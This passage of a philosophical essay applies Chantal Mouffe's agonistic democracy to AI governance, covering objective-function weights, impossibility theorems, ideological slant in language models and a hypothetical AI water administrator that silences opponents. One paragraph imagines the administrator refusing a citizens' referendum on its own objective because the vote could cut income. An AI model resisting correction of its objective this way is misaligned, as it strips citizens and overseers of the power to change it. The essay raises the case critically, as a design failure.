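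Postwar Germany's constitutional thinkers took up a different solution, "militant democracy", in which a democracy may curb the rights of people who would use them to abolish it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces some of this to Schmitt, who argued before 1933 that no majority could lawfully vote away the fundamentals of a constitution, and used the argument against a Nazi seizure of power by legal means. Germany's constitutional court can now ban a party, but Schmitt had fiercely opposed making a court the protector of the constitution, because the judges would be deciding the political identity of the people while claiming only to apply the law. Mouffe could make much the same complaint, though she is closer to the German solution than this suggests. She says that people in a liberal democracy may contest where to limit popular sovereignty in the name of liberty, but not whether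 limiting it is legitimate.

William Connolly and Bonnie Honig, two other prominent agonists, put less weight on the division between friends and enemies. Connolly is more interested in how people hold their own identities. In Lowndes and Paxton's account, he holds that people define themselves by comparison with what they are not, and he calls on Muslims and non-Muslims to give up rigid understandings of faith and become more receptive to one another. Honig discusses ancient Greek ostracism, which kept the contest open by removing citizens who had become too dominant, whereas Mouffe excludes people who reject the common principles.

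Mouffe objects that Connolly and Honig leave open the possibility of a politics that coincides completely with ethics, and she does not share their optimism. Connolly's approach may soften conflict more than Mouffe's where people are willing to try it, but it also requires more of them. A devout believer who is asked to hold her faith less rigidly may feel she is being asked to give some of it up. Mouffe lets her be as certain as she likes, as long as she accepts that her opponents have a right to defend their views.

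### Can the restraint hold?

Some critics think that anyone who starts from Schmitt will have trouble stopping where Mouffe does. Neocleous, in *Friend or Enemy*, attacks attempts to build a "socialist Schmittianism" and calls it a "wilfully dangerous illusion" to think that Schmitt's arguments can contribute to a socialist theory of liberal democracy. The warning applies to a tendency on the left that plainly includes Mouffe's project.

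Mouffe's concept of hegemony makes the worry more specific. In her account, each adversary tries to establish its own hegemony. But the more natural one side's arrangement seems, the more its opponents look like cranks rather than legitimate opponents. A party that took the struggle seriously would therefore have a reason to undermine the conditions that keep it a struggle between adversaries. Only the party's commitment to liberty and equality counts against doing so, and the party interprets those values for itself.

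Mouffe replies to critics of her use of Schmitt that one can use his critique of liberalism to strengthen liberalism, though he had no such aim. This is logically correct, since accepting someone's diagnosis doesn't commit anyone to his remedy, but it doesn't answer the worry about motives. Her better answer is that more than goodwill restrains the parties. If elections are regular and the opposition can organize, a governing party that overreaches risks losing. It also has reason to respect the opposition's rights because it may soon need them itself. This is a familiar liberal argument, and it makes the safety of agonism depend on its institutions.

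Critics also find Mouffe's theory least developed on institutions. Lowndes and Paxton discuss the complaint that agonism has an "institutional deficit", meaning that agonists criticize other theories of democracy without proposing arrangements of their own. They also consider a more radical objection, that agonists cannot have institutions at all, because building a value into an institution puts it beyond contest. They reject this objection because citizens can dispute an institution's rules while using it, as participants did in Porto Alegre, Brazil, where residents ranked the city's spending priorities and had a direct say in how the process worked. They conclude that the design of agonistic institutions should itself stay contestable and provisional.

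One proposal for putting Mouffe's own version of agonism into practice combines referendums with citizens' assemblies. A referendum makes people take sides and engages their passions. In an assembly, opponents meet and may learn to see each other as legitimate. An example is the assembly of 161 citizens that considered electoral reform in British Columbia in 2004, in three stages of information, deliberation and voting. Under the proposal, such a body would become agonistic by shifting from deliberation towards contestation and being open about whose voices the discussion or the decision had left out.

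This shows that agonists can have institutions, but the British Columbia assembly was designed for deliberation, so Mouffe's opponents deserve at least as much credit for its merits. Parliamentary opposition is a better example for her. In Britain the state pays the leader of the opposition a salary, although the job consists largely of trying to remove the government. Mouffe prefers parties with clearly different programmes, which suggests that she wants existing institutions to work differently more than she wants new ones. If so, the deficit is smaller than her critics claim, though she still has to explain which institutions are essential.

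### Four conditions for adversarial politics

The following conditions are a partial reconstruction of that account, based on what Mouffe says about adversaries. She does not list them herself.

1. **Opponents may organize and speak.** This follows from the definition of an adversary as someone whose right to defend her ideas is not in question. Freedom of speech for individuals is not enough, because Mouffe thinks that political passions are collective and need channels, which in practice means parties, unions and movements.
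2. **Rival projects are on offer.** In Electra, Mouffe says that citizens must be able to choose between real alternatives. Her standard example of failure is the "third way" of Tony Blair and Bill Clinton. She argues that it accepted the neo-liberal order it inherited and dismissed people who objected as "forces of conservatism".
3. **The winner can be replaced.** Mouffe writes that in a properly understood liberal democracy no victory can be final. She also draws on the French philosopher Claude Lefort, who described power in a democracy as "an empty place", which nobody occupies by right as a prince once did.
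4. **The winner admits that its victory was a political choice.** This is the responsibility that, as she argues against deliberative democrats, people take on when they close a debate. It also reflects her view that no group in a democracy may claim to represent the whole of society.

A society can meet some of these conditions but not others. If two parties with nearly identical programmes take turns in office, the first and third conditions are met but the second is not. A monarch who allows a lively press and several parties but appoints every government himself may meet the first two but not the third. A freely elected government that tells voters there is no alternative to its budget fails the fourth.

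The conditions also do not guarantee that people will behave as adversaries. The 2016 British referendum on leaving the European Union offered a real choice, and both sides campaigned freely, but Lowndes and Paxton think it left a legacy of antagonism. They attribute this to poor information and a lack of places for respectful argument. They also cite a Home Office report that hate crimes rose by 41% in the month after the vote. The rise suggests a hostile atmosphere, but it is weak evidence about how political opponents treated each other, because the victims need not have been on the other side of the referendum, or even have had a vote.

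The fourth condition is the most demanding, and few governments meet it consistently. Finance ministers routinely present their choices as required by the figures. If one such speech turned opponents into enemies, hardly any country would have had adversarial politics for long. In an ordinary democracy, the third condition makes up for much of this, since voters who don't believe the minister can replace her with somebody who reads the figures differently. The fourth condition matters more when a government is harder to replace, because people who can't remove it depend more on its willingness to admit that it could have chosen otherwise.

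## Whose values does an AI's objective function carry?

A government can admit that it might have chosen otherwise only if somebody can find the choices it made. These choices are hard to find in an objective function because the public sees only the result of a calculation. Laclau and Mouffe's theory of hegemony describes a similar effect across a whole society, where a decision that could have gone another way comes to look like the natural order.

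### From separate demands to a settled order

Laclau (2005), in *On Populist Reason*, imagines migrants from the countryside who settle in shantytowns outside a growing industrial city. Some have housing problems and ask the local authorities for help. If the authorities help, the matter ends. If they don't, these residents may notice that their neighbours are waiting too, for water, a clinic or a school. The unmet requests pile up, turn into claims, and open a gap between the residents and the officials. Laclau's example stops about there, but extending it can illustrate the rest of the theory.

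In *Hegemony and Socialist Strategy*, Laclau and Mouffe (1985) define *articulation* as any practice that connects separate elements in a way that changes their identity. A request for a tap in one street is about plumbing, but it becomes a complaint about how the city treats the poor once residents list it with their demands about the school and the clinic as proof that the city neglects them. The residents did not have to connect the demands this way. A landowners' party could have cited the same missing tap as a reason to clear the settlement.

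The demands now form a *chain of equivalence*, linked by little except that the same authorities have refused them all. The authorities can still break the chain by granting the demands one at a time, which Laclau and Mouffe call the logic of difference. They credit Benjamin Disraeli, the Victorian prime minister, with doing this to the popular movements of his day under the slogan of "one nation". An AI administrator that dealt with every request separately would do the same, whether or not anyone intended it.

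Laclau and Mouffe think that no word ever has a final meaning, but that people could not argue or organize unless some words kept a stable meaning for a while and helped fix the meanings of others. They call these words *nodal points*. Suppose "housing" becomes one. People then see a tap as part of a proper home, a school as part of a proper neighbourhood, and the land under their huts as a place to live instead of an investment.

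"Housing" may also become an *empty signifier*. A woman with a sound roof, whose children have no school, can march behind a "Housing" banner because the word has come to stand for all the movement's demands. It can stand for them all only by becoming less specific. But it never completely loses its original meaning, and if the movement wins, the people with bad roofs will probably be helped first. Laclau uses the term hegemony for this relation, in which one particular demand represents a whole that it cannot match.

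Finally, suppose the movement takes over the council, which begins to allot new houses by a points table. Families get points for children and for years in the settlement, but lodgers who rent a room get none. The lodgers object and lose. Thirty years later the clerks still use the table, and nobody remembers the argument. Laclau and Mouffe borrow the philosopher Edmund Husserl's word *sedimentation* for this kind of forgetting. The opposite is *reactivation*, as when a lodger's granddaughter finds the minutes and asks why the council chose that table. In *On the Political*, Mouffe (2005) says that every society depends on sedimentation, since people cannot question all their arrangements at once.

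The shantytown is imaginary, though Laclau says it matches a common situation. His real case comes from the historian George Rudé's work on the corn riots around Paris in 1775. The riots spread from place to place by example, but the rioters had no wider language to connect their grievance with anyone else's. Within a generation, talk of liberty and the rights of man had aligned the lower and middle classes against a common enemy. This fits the theory, but Rudé also points out that the rioters of 1775 faced the army, the Church, the government and the property owners together, so they might have lost whatever words they had used. The theory is better at describing how a coalition came together than at predicting which demand will lead it.

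### The choices inside an objective function

The points table is already a crude objective function. Suppose the city replaces the clerks with an AI administrator and tells it to provide decent housing. The AI's designers have to make many decisions before it can calculate anything.

Designers first choose what to measure. Anything they leave out has, in effect, a weight of zero. People who care about it are worse off than people who think a weight is too low, because they have no number to dispute. Designers then need measurable proxies for things nobody can measure directly. For example, they might measure "decent housing" as square metres under a permanent roof. A family that accepts a smaller home to stay near its work would then count as worse housed than one that moves to a larger home on the edge of town. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural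 Value Alignment Problem*, treats bad proxies as one source of misalignment, but points out that a system with a perfectly specified objective may still serve one group at the expense of another.

The designers also decide whose data count. LaCroix gives the example of predictive policing systems, which learn from past arrests. Arrest records depend on where police look as well as where crimes occur, and the communities most affected are the least able to correct the system. In the shantytown, a system trained on water bills would have plenty of data on householders but almost none on lodgers.

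Consultation does not remove these choices. Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, describes a two-year project with 30 community organizations to tune an image generator to local ideas of an inclusive public space. Participants proposed 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, including safety, comfort and accessibility. The project gathered 37,710 comparisons of image pairs, and the researchers used majority voting to combine judgements on several criteria into one preference for each pair. People then favoured the tuned model over the original more often than the reverse, but many comparisons were neutral. Mushkani worries that neutral verdicts can conceal ambiguity or real disagreement.

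He coins the term "ontological flattening" for turning a contested idea into a fixed category or rule that passes for neutral. He offers his own project as an illustration. He accepts that every system has to simplify, and he does not object when designers record dissent and let the people affected revise the categories. So the case shows where value judgements enter even a careful, well-meant process, but it does not show that these particular judgements did any harm.

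Statisticians already know that an index depends on its ingredients. The most useful idea Laclau and Mouffe add here is articulation, the practice of linking elements in a way that changes what each one is. Suppose the settlement's elected committee has always had the right to decide where the paths go. When the designers put local control into a formula with growth, they set a rate of exchange between the two, and enough growth can now make up for the loss of the committee. People who regarded the committee's power as a right may therefore object to *any* weight, even a generous one. They are disputing what kind of thing local control is, so a designer who offers to raise the weight has misunderstood their objection.

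### Are "welfare", "safety" and "alignment" empty signifiers?

"Welfare" fits Laclau's description well. A trade unionist who wants higher wages, a pensioner who wants a shorter wait for an operation and an economist who wants more efficient markets can all support a government that promises to maximize welfare, though each understands the promise differently.

The word cannot stay empty inside the administrator, though, because designers have to define it exactly enough to compute, perhaps as average income adjusted for health. The administrator would then win public support with a vague word while acting on a specific internal definition, and many supporters might discover the difference only when a decision went against them. Politicians also win support with vague words, but their slogans seldom commit them to a formula.

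"Safety" is a partial fit. Residents who want more police patrols and residents who fear the police can both ask for a safe street, and Mushkani includes safety among the qualities that have no stable visual form. Its opposite, danger, also helps to unite people, since Laclau thinks such unity depends on something that everyone rejects. But much of the word's meaning is fixed. A bridge that collapses under normal traffic is unsafe by any definition, and engineers can test for that without settling a political dispute.

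"Alignment" fits Laclau's idea of an empty signifier least well. LaCroix objects that the usual definition, an AI system that acts in accordance with human intentions or values, doesn't specify whose values. That makes the term incomplete rather than empty, just as "taller" is incomplete until someone says taller than whom. The term does bring together researchers who want quite different things, but an empty signifier brings together the unmet demands of a public, and few people outside the field have ever demanded alignment by name.

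### Three policies and one formula

Suppose an AI administrator has to choose one of three development policies for a region. Analysts have scored each policy out of 10 for growth (*G*), equality (*E*) and local autonomy (*A*), and everybody accepts the scores. The administrator picks the policy with the highest total, which it calculates as

*S* = *w*₁*G* + *w*₂*E* + *w*₃*A*,

where the three weights add up to 1.

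| Policy | Growth | Equality | Autonomy | Total at 0.6/0.2/0.2 | Total at 0.2/0.6/0.2 | Total at 0.2/0.2/0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 3 | 2 | **6.4** | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Y | 5 | 8 | 4 | 5.4 | **6.6** | 5.0 |
| Z | 3 | 5 | 9 | 4.6 | 5.4 | **7.0** |

If growth gets the largest weight, X wins with 0.6 × 9 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.4. If equality does, Y wins with 6.6, and if autonomy does, Z wins with 7.0. The arithmetic is neutral, since anyone who accepts the scores and the weights has to accept the winner, but the weights themselves are not. As with the traffic lights, more data might correct the scores but could not settle the weights. Mouffe says that political questions require a choice between conflicting alternatives and are not technical issues for experts to solve. The example supports her on the weights, though scoring may be a suitable job for experts.

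Equal weights, which seem an obvious compromise, produce a tie between Y and Z at about 5.7. Suppose a technician then rescales each measure so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 10, a common way to make measures comparable. Y now beats Z by 5.4 to 4.7. The technician has settled a dispute between supporters of equality and supporters of autonomy through what seemed a routine technical step.

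Leaving out a measure can matter even more. If the designers drop autonomy and weight the other two equally, Z comes last. If they treat autonomy as a right and rule out any policy that scores below a minimum they set at 5, Z is the only policy left, whatever the weights.

Not every disagreement about weights matters politically, however. Someone who prefers weights of 0.5/0.3/0.2 to 0.6/0.2/0.2 still gets X, by 5.8 to 5.7. A fourth policy that scored 2 on everything would lose to Y and Z under any weights, like the flood defence that saved neither the houses nor the burial ground.

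### What the impossibility theorems prove

Citizens could rank the policies and have their rankings combined, but the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this approach has limits. He set conditions for a rule that combines individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. The rule should produce a complete and consistent ranking from any set of individual rankings. It should put one option above another whenever everybody does. And its ranking of two options should depend only on how individuals rank those two. Arrow proved that, for a finite group of voters, only dictatorships, in which one person's preferences always prevail, satisfy all these conditions.

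Suppose three groups of equal size vote on the three policies, each using one set of weights from the table. Y beats X by two groups to one and beats Z by the same margin, so majority voting selects Y. Now suppose the autonomy group gives growth more weight than it does in the table, weighting the measures 0.4/0.1/0.5. It then scores Z at 6.2, X at 4.9 and Y at 4.8. One majority now prefers X to Y, another prefers Y to Z, and a third prefers Z to X. No policy beats both of the others, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result.

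Arrow's proof concerns rankings, and an objective function that adds up numerical scores uses more information than a ranking contains. Designers can therefore avoid his result, but only by comparing how much different people gain or lose on a common scale. Somebody has to choose that scale as well as the weights.

Two later results concern fairness between groups. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan (2016) showed that three reasonable requirements for risk scores conflict unless prediction is perfect or both groups have the same rate of the predicted outcome. The first is that a given score should mean the same probability in each group. The second is that people who turn out to have the predicted outcome should receive the same average score in each group, and the third is that people who don't should too. Alexandra Chouldechova (2017) proved a similar result for systems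 that either flag a person or don't.

Suppose a tax authority uses a system to choose whom to audit in two districts of 100 taxpayers each, and 50 people under-report their income in the first district and 20 in the second. In both districts, the system catches 80% of under-reporters, and 80% of the people it flags are guilty. It must then flag 50 people in the first district, 10 of them wrongly, and 20 in the second, 4 of them wrongly. So 20% of honest taxpayers in the first district (10 of 50) face needless audits, but only 5% in the second (4 of 80). As long as the system makes mistakes and the rates of under-reporting differ, engineers could equalize the rates of needless audits only by letting the districts differ in the share of under-reporters caught or the share of flagged people who are guilty.

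These theorems support step 1 of the agonistic objection by showing that some attractive standards cannot all be met, and no proof determines which to drop, but they do not show that politics is antagonistic. Arrow's theorem applies equally to three friends choosing a restaurant, who may fail to find a consistent ranking and remain on good terms. Arrow also takes individual rankings as fixed, so his theorem does not address whether people might come to agree by talking. Under the fairness results, an honest taxpayer in the first district has a complaint against the system, but this does not make the second district her enemy. As with conflicting values, hostility requires something more, such as articulation by a politician who tells the first district that the state despises it.

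### The politics of language models

Language models also seem to carry political values, even though nobody writes their weights by hand. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, tested 19 models on 3,991 political figures, using whichever of the six official United Nations languages each model supported. Earlier researchers had mostly given models political questionnaires, and the answers tended to change with the wording. Buyl and colleagues instead asked each model to describe a person, with a plain prompt such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." They then showed the description to the same model in a new conversation and asked what its writer probably thought of Snowden, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. They also tagged each figure with the causes they had supported or opposed, to compare the models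 cause by cause.

The models differed most on a scale from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, which accounted for 54.7% of the variation. The language of the prompt and the home region of the developer both affected the results. American models prompted in English were more favourable than Chinese models prompted in Chinese to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, and less favourable, with some exceptions, to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini favoured figures associated with inclusion and sustainability, while xAI's Grok favoured those associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance.

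Companies have since replaced most of these models, so the overall pattern matters more than the positions of particular products. The list of figures leans towards the West, especially the United States. Another weakness is that each model judges its own description, and a model that gives a slanted description of Snowden may also be slanted in what it counts as neutral.

The evidence does not fully support the word "creators" in the title, since Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify causes. They reason that language alone cannot explain the results, because models from different regions also differed, and that choices about training texts and later tuning probably played a part. Teuken provides some support for this, since its German developers set out to reflect European values and the model's results in French and Spanish were strongly progressive. But developers can also pass on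 a slant unintentionally by using the texts that are easiest to get.

Buyl and colleagues cite Mouffe and present their results as evidence that neutrality is itself a cultural and ideological notion. The results don't support so strong a conclusion. If nineteen clocks show different times, at most one is right, but there could still be a correct time. The results do show that when a developer calls a model neutral, many rival developers could make the same claim about very different models.

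The researchers add that the diversity of models would be healthy under Mouffe's theory, and they want regulators to prevent monopolies. This advice makes sense for a market in chatbots, where a reader who distrusts one model can try another. It is of little help to people under an AI administrator with final say, because such an administrator has a monopoly by definition.

### Does writing the weights down expose the politics?

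There is a good argument that an objective function is the reverse of a hegemony, which works by going unnoticed. Anyone can see the 0.6 in front of "growth" in a written formula, but ministers trade growth against local autonomy all the time and hardly ever say at what rate. If an administrator had to publish its weights, an opposition could campaign for 0.4, work out which decisions would change, and show voters the list. In Laclau and Mouffe's terms, publishing the weights would keep them open to reactivation. The engineers could also change the number in an afternoon, while a society's common sense may take a generation to change.

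This is a serious point in favour of explicit objectives, and in this respect a published formula would be better than many existing budgets. The advantage is limited, though, because sedimentation does not require secrecy. The council could have pinned its points table to the wall of the housing office for thirty years. People would have read it to see how many points they had, and few would have asked why lodgers got none. Published weights also don't show which measures the designers left out or the rescaling that gave Y its win over Z, and the power to edit the weights helps only the people who hold it.

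The argument also assumes that there are weights to publish, which many modern systems do not have. A common way to train a language model is to show people pairs of its answers, ask which is better, train a second model to predict their choices, and adjust the language model until the second model rates its answers highly. These people may have cared about growth and autonomy, but their views are now spread across an enormous number of unlabeled parameters. The trained system may also pursue something that was only correlated with high ratings in training. The engineers can therefore publish every parameter and still be unable to explain how the system would trade one value against another.

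Outsiders can still learn something by testing such a system, as Buyl and colleagues did. Suppose an auditor offers an administrator the three policies and it picks X. If its weight on autonomy is 0.2, its weight on growth must be at least about 0.49, and more choices would narrow the range. Citizens could argue about the resulting estimate, which would partly replace a written formula.

But the method depends on the system behaving as if it had stable weights, and Buyl and colleagues found that the same model's judgements changed with the language of the prompt. An administrator built on such a model might value local autonomy more highly when officials described a case in French than when they described it in Arabic. Nobody would have decided on that difference, so no minister could honestly defend it as a political choice. The developers did choose the training texts, the people who compared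 the answers and the instructions those people followed, and they could at least be required to disclose all three.

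## Would an AI administrator leave room for legitimate opponents?

Once citizens learn which values an AI administrator is pursuing, some will want it to pursue different ones. Under an ordinary government, these people would be the opposition. The third step of the agonistic objection predicts that if the administrator presents its objective as the rational one, they will instead look mistaken or bad. A hypothetical case helps test this prediction.

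Suppose an AI administrator with final say allocates a river's water in a dry region. After supplying households, it divides the rest between family farms in the upper valley, which have always used 50 million cubic metres a year, and greenhouses near the coast, which have used 30 million. A cubic metre earns €0.30 on the farms and €1.50 in the greenhouses. The administrator maximizes the region's income from its water, so it moves 30 million cubic metres a year from the farms to the greenhouses. The greenhouses gain €45 million a year and the farms lose €9 million, which leaves the region €36 million better off. The administrator uses €12 million of this to compensate the farmers.

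The farmers check the figures and find them correct. They accept that the compensation will leave them slightly richer. They still object because they want the upper valley to remain a place where people farm, and they think the region should use its water to keep as many farms going as it can.

### How a political objection becomes an error

The farmers start by appealing. The form has boxes for errors in measurements, forecasts or payments, because a reviewer could correct those. The farmers leave the boxes blank and use the bottom of the page to write about the valley. They receive a reply confirming that the calculation was correct, which they had never disputed.

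*The Chancellor Trap* (2026), which warns that automated systems can cut rulers off from what their policies do to people, describes a much harsher real system. It raised debts against welfare recipients and treated the debts as correct unless the recipients proved otherwise. Complaints hardly reached the top until the scale of the injustice forced a Royal Commission. But the recipients could at least sometimes prove that a debt was wrong, whereas the farmers could not use a payslip or meter reading to prove that a region ought to keep its farms.

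The farmers' objection can also disappear as noise, in the statistician's sense. Engineers often train AI systems on people's choices between two options, using a formula that assumes a single scale of value for everyone. If *d* is the difference in value between options A and B, the formula gives the probability that a person chooses A as

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᵈ).

Suppose 70% of residents choose the new allocation and 30% choose the old one. The formula then puts the new allocation ahead by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The result would be the same if every resident mildly preferred the new allocation and picked the old one by mistake 30% of the time, so the formula cannot distinguish a minority with a firm, considered view from slight carelessness across the whole population. Designers who thought the difference mattered could tell the two cases apart by asking the same people several times.

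Next, the farmers put up posters saying "The machine is killing our valley." If the administrator also corrects false claims about public policy, it may label the posters misleading, because it forecasts that incomes in the valley will rise. That forecast may well be right, but the farmers meant that the farms would close, which the administrator also forecasts.

None of this requires malice or a faulty calculation. Innerarity warns that people who value exactness may come to treat any questioning of a decision as inappropriate. He thinks they misunderstand what politics is for, since it begins when people have collected the data, consulted the experts and argued at length, and it still isn't clear what to do. He therefore thinks politics is not a problem algorithms can solve, and calls an AI takeover of democracy "epistemically impossible", meaning that it could happen but wouldn't improve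 decisions.

He gives two main reasons for this. The weaker is his claim about ambiguity, which language models have already undermined. He describes algorithms as following "if… then" rules, and says a child can recognize a cat after seeing two pictures while a machine needs an enormous number.

Innerarity's other ground is contingency. Political decisions could always go another way, because the reasons for them are never overwhelming. This doesn't depend on any weakness in machines, since even a perfect model of the river would not determine whether to keep the valley farmed. But it also doesn't show that a machine couldn't choose, or would choose worse than a council. The remaining question is who is entitled to choose, and Innerarity answers that a democracy owes its legitimacy to the people's authorization, even if it also tends to decide well. This is a good reason to reject the reply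 the farmers received, though it is no longer an epistemic one.

### Nobody to defeat and nobody to blame

The farmers give up on appeals and found a party, Living Valley. There are only 4,000 of them, so they could never win an election alone, but they might ally with valley shopkeepers, anglers who want more water left in the river, and coastal residents tired of looking at plastic sheeting. In a democracy, that alliance could take over the regional council, but under the administrator it has no office to win.

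The alliance could still have some influence. In a summary of his work on algorithmic governance, König says that such systems may be highly responsive to individual preferences and able to accommodate many different ones, yet remain different in kind from democratic politics. The administrator might find that anglers would pay for deeper pools, and so leave more water in the river. But it would be treating Living Valley's members as people with preferences to satisfy, when they want to govern. The system would lack a "splitting of the summit" between government and opposition, a phrase Mouffe (2002) borrows from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann in *Politics and Passions*.

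Elections also let people lose without giving up their views. In *On the Political*, Mouffe discusses Elias Canetti, who described a parliamentary vote as what is left of a battle once both sides have renounced killing. An outvoted member accepts the result because he admits defeat, but he still believes in his case. The farmers never lose a vote. They learn that they were wrong, which is harder to accept than being outvoted, and they have no set date on which to try again. Wichers makes a similar point in *Democracy Needs Friction To Function*, an essay on AI tools for public debate, where she says that democracy "institutionalizes losing". Opposition rights, judicial review and second chambers keep the losing side in the argument, but the losing side of an algorithm, she writes, "has no standing".

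If the farmers can't remove anyone, they may at least want somebody to answer for the decision. The regional governor tells them, truthfully, that the administrator sets the allocations. The engineers say, also truthfully, that they built what a commission asked for, but that commission dissolved ten years ago. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) describes a real plan with a similar appeal. Albania's government announced that an AI avatar would choose suppliers for public contracts worth more than a billion dollars a year, to take discretion away from people. Albanians who dislike the results can still vote against the government that introduced the avatar, but Living Valley's supporters have no such government to vote against.

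In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, Volkov doubts whether algorithms owe the public any duties, and therefore concludes that critics need new grounds for calling rule by algorithms illegitimate. The agonistic objection may provide such grounds, because it concerns what opponents can do and doesn't depend on whether a machine can owe anybody a duty.

### From mistaken to bad

So far the farmers look mistaken, but nobody has called them wicked. Mouffe thinks that politicians who deny having adversaries end up with enemies. According to her, politics in Western Europe had come to be "played out in the moral register", with a struggle between right and wrong in place of one between right and left. She blames this partly on theorists such as Ulrich Beck and Anthony Giddens, who thought that the left–right divide had become obsolete. In her reading, the only radical opponents they could imagine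 were "traditionalists" and "fundamentalists" who stood in the way of progress. (Beck and Giddens also wanted to open expert institutions to public challenge, so they would have had objections of their own to an AI administrator.)

Her main domestic example is Austria in 2000, when the conservatives formed a coalition with a right-wing populist party. The other fourteen governments of the European Union imposed diplomatic sanctions before the coalition had, in her view, done anything to deserve them. She argues that denouncing the Austrians united politicians of left and right as "good democrats" and let them avoid examining their own policies. This may be true of some politicians, but others could reasonably have judged the party by its record. Moral language is also normal in adversarial politics. A social democrat who calls a tax unjust is making a moral criticism, which her opponent can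 answer in parliament. Such criticism does harm when it implies that the opponent should have no say.

In *Politics and Passions*, Mouffe wrote that people outside the consensus are "dismissed as archaic or condemned as evil". The farmers would probably be dismissed before they were condemned. As long as they only complain, people on the coast can regard them as relics, attached to an unprofitable way of life. Suppose they then block the canal. Each week that the water stays in the valley costs the region about €700,000, and the administrator publishes that figure alongside the number of nurses it would pay for. If the allocation were one party's policy, the farmers would be harming that party's supporters to benefit their own side. When people believe that the allocation is best for everyone, the same blockade looks like an attack on the public.

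This is plausible, but it doesn't necessarily follow. Doctors think patients who refuse treatment are mistaken, but don't usually hate them. The objection's third step is therefore strongest in claiming that opponents will look mistaken. They are likely to look morally bad mainly when their resistance makes other people worse off, as effective resistance usually does.

### Which feature does the damage?

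The farmers can still organize and speak, but the other three conditions for adversarial politics no longer hold in the region. Voters can't choose the farmers' programme, nobody can replace the administrator, and the administrator does not admit that its allocation was a political choice.

Attributing all of this to "the algorithm" conflates three features that can occur separately: the administrator optimizes, it presents its objective as rational, and nobody can remove it.

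| Who allocates the water | Optimizes? | Claims its objective is the rational one? | Irremovable? | What the farmers can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An elected council that uses AI to pursue its stated priorities | Yes | No | No | Win the next election |
| An elected minister who says that the AI's results leave no alternative | Yes | Yes | No | Persuade voters that there is one, and win |
| A hereditary prince who does as he likes | No | No | Yes | Petition or rebel |
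| An AI administrator that admits its objective was chosen | Yes | No | Yes | Argue, with no means of winning |
| An AI administrator that claims to be neutral | Yes | Yes | Yes | Appeal against the calculation |

Optimization does little harm by itself. Wichers says that "to optimize is to choose" and that better objective functions can't solve the problem. She is right that a choice is unavoidable, but a council also chooses when it votes through a water budget, and farmers who lose out can accept that because they can fight the next election. Most of what she objects to comes from the losers having no standing to contest the decision, and a human council could deny them that too.

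The case of the prince suggests that opponents are harmed most by being unable to remove whoever governs them. The prince has no theory about the best use of water, yet the farmers still have no lawful way to beat him. But everyone can see that the prince's will is only his will, an advantage the farmers lose under the neutral administrator.

Comparisons between algorithmic government and Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* raise the same issue. Hobbes argued that people should escape civil war by handing their right to govern themselves to a sovereign. In *Dissecting the Algorithmic Leviathan*, König (2020) argues that algorithmic governance likewise requires compliance without contestation to produce satisfying results. *Erasing Agonism* (2026), published in *Philosophy & Social Criticism*, accepts some of the similarities but argues that algorithmic governance goes further than Hobbes's scheme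 in suppressing contestation.

Hobbes's theory suggests one way this could be true. For him, the sovereign's commands are law because the subjects have authorized him, whether or not the commands are wise, so a subject can obey while privately thinking the sovereign is a fool. Under an administrator that presents its objective as rational, people are expected to agree as well as obey. In other respects "further" would be an exaggeration, since Hobbes allowed his sovereign to censor doctrines that threatened the peace, and the farmers can print whatever posters they like.

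The three features also reinforce one another. If people believe that the objective is the rational one, they have little reason to want a way of replacing it, so the claim to rationality protects the administrator's position. Optimization can protect it too. Suppose Living Valley collects 100,000 signatures for a referendum on the objective, and the administrator evaluates the petition as it evaluates everything else, by the effect on the region's income from water. It will forecast that the farmers might win and that income would then fall, so it will refuse. This can happen without the system having any desire for power, if its designers forget to exempt the objective from being judged by itself.

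The third step, as stated, relies entirely on how the administrator presents its objective. The presentation explains why opponents lose respect, but they lose their place in the political order mainly because nobody can remove the administrator or change its objective.

### Courts and central banks

A defender of the administrator can reply that democracies already hand decisions to bodies that voters can't remove, such as courts and central banks, whose members stay in office when a government falls. Some of these officials claim only to apply the law or follow the evidence. A rise in interest rates can cause families to lose their homes, yet few of those families become enemies of the state.

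Mouffe would not accept the comparison as a defence, because she thinks democracies already rely too much on judges. She criticizes Rawls for treating the US Supreme Court as the best example of public reason, and Ronald Dworkin, a liberal philosopher of law, for believing that judges can better resolve fundamental questions about employment, education and censorship. But her criticism doesn't explain why most people put up with courts and central banks.

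Part of the explanation is that elected politicians can usually change what these bodies are for. New Zealand's parliament added employment to its central bank's objectives in 2018, and a new government removed it in 2023. Britain's government sets the Bank of England's inflation target. The European Central Bank's primary objective, price stability, is harder to change because it is set in a treaty, and every member state would have to agree to an amendment. But people still know who could change it and how.

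A central bank also has a narrow remit. A family hurt by high interest rates can ask the government for tax relief or cheaper housing, and vote for a party that promises them. If one administrator controls water, taxes and housing under a single objective, families have no other institution to turn to.

Courts have wider powers over basic rights, but they recognize losing arguments in an unusual way. When the US Supreme Court upheld racial segregation on trains in 1896, it published Justice John Marshall Harlan's dissent with its judgment. In 1954 the court ruled against segregation in schools. Courts sometimes create lasting bitterness, most obviously over abortion in the United States. But opponents of abortion there could spend almost fifty years trying to change the Supreme Court's membership, and in 2022 the court overturned *Roe v. Wade*.

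The comparison does show that the third condition for adversarial politics, that the winner can be replaced, is too strict if it requires that voters be able to dismiss every official. It may be enough that they can reopen the objective an official serves. An AI water board would pass this test if an elected parliament could rewrite its objective, and Living Valley could then campaign for a majority in that parliament. But that board would be a delegated decision-maker, so the comparison does not defend giving an AI administrator final say.

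### An administrator that admits its objective was chosen

The administrator could also be candid. It might write to the farmers that its allocation follows from a decision to put income first, that reasonable people would decide otherwise, and that keeping the farms would cost the region €36 million a year, or €72 per resident.

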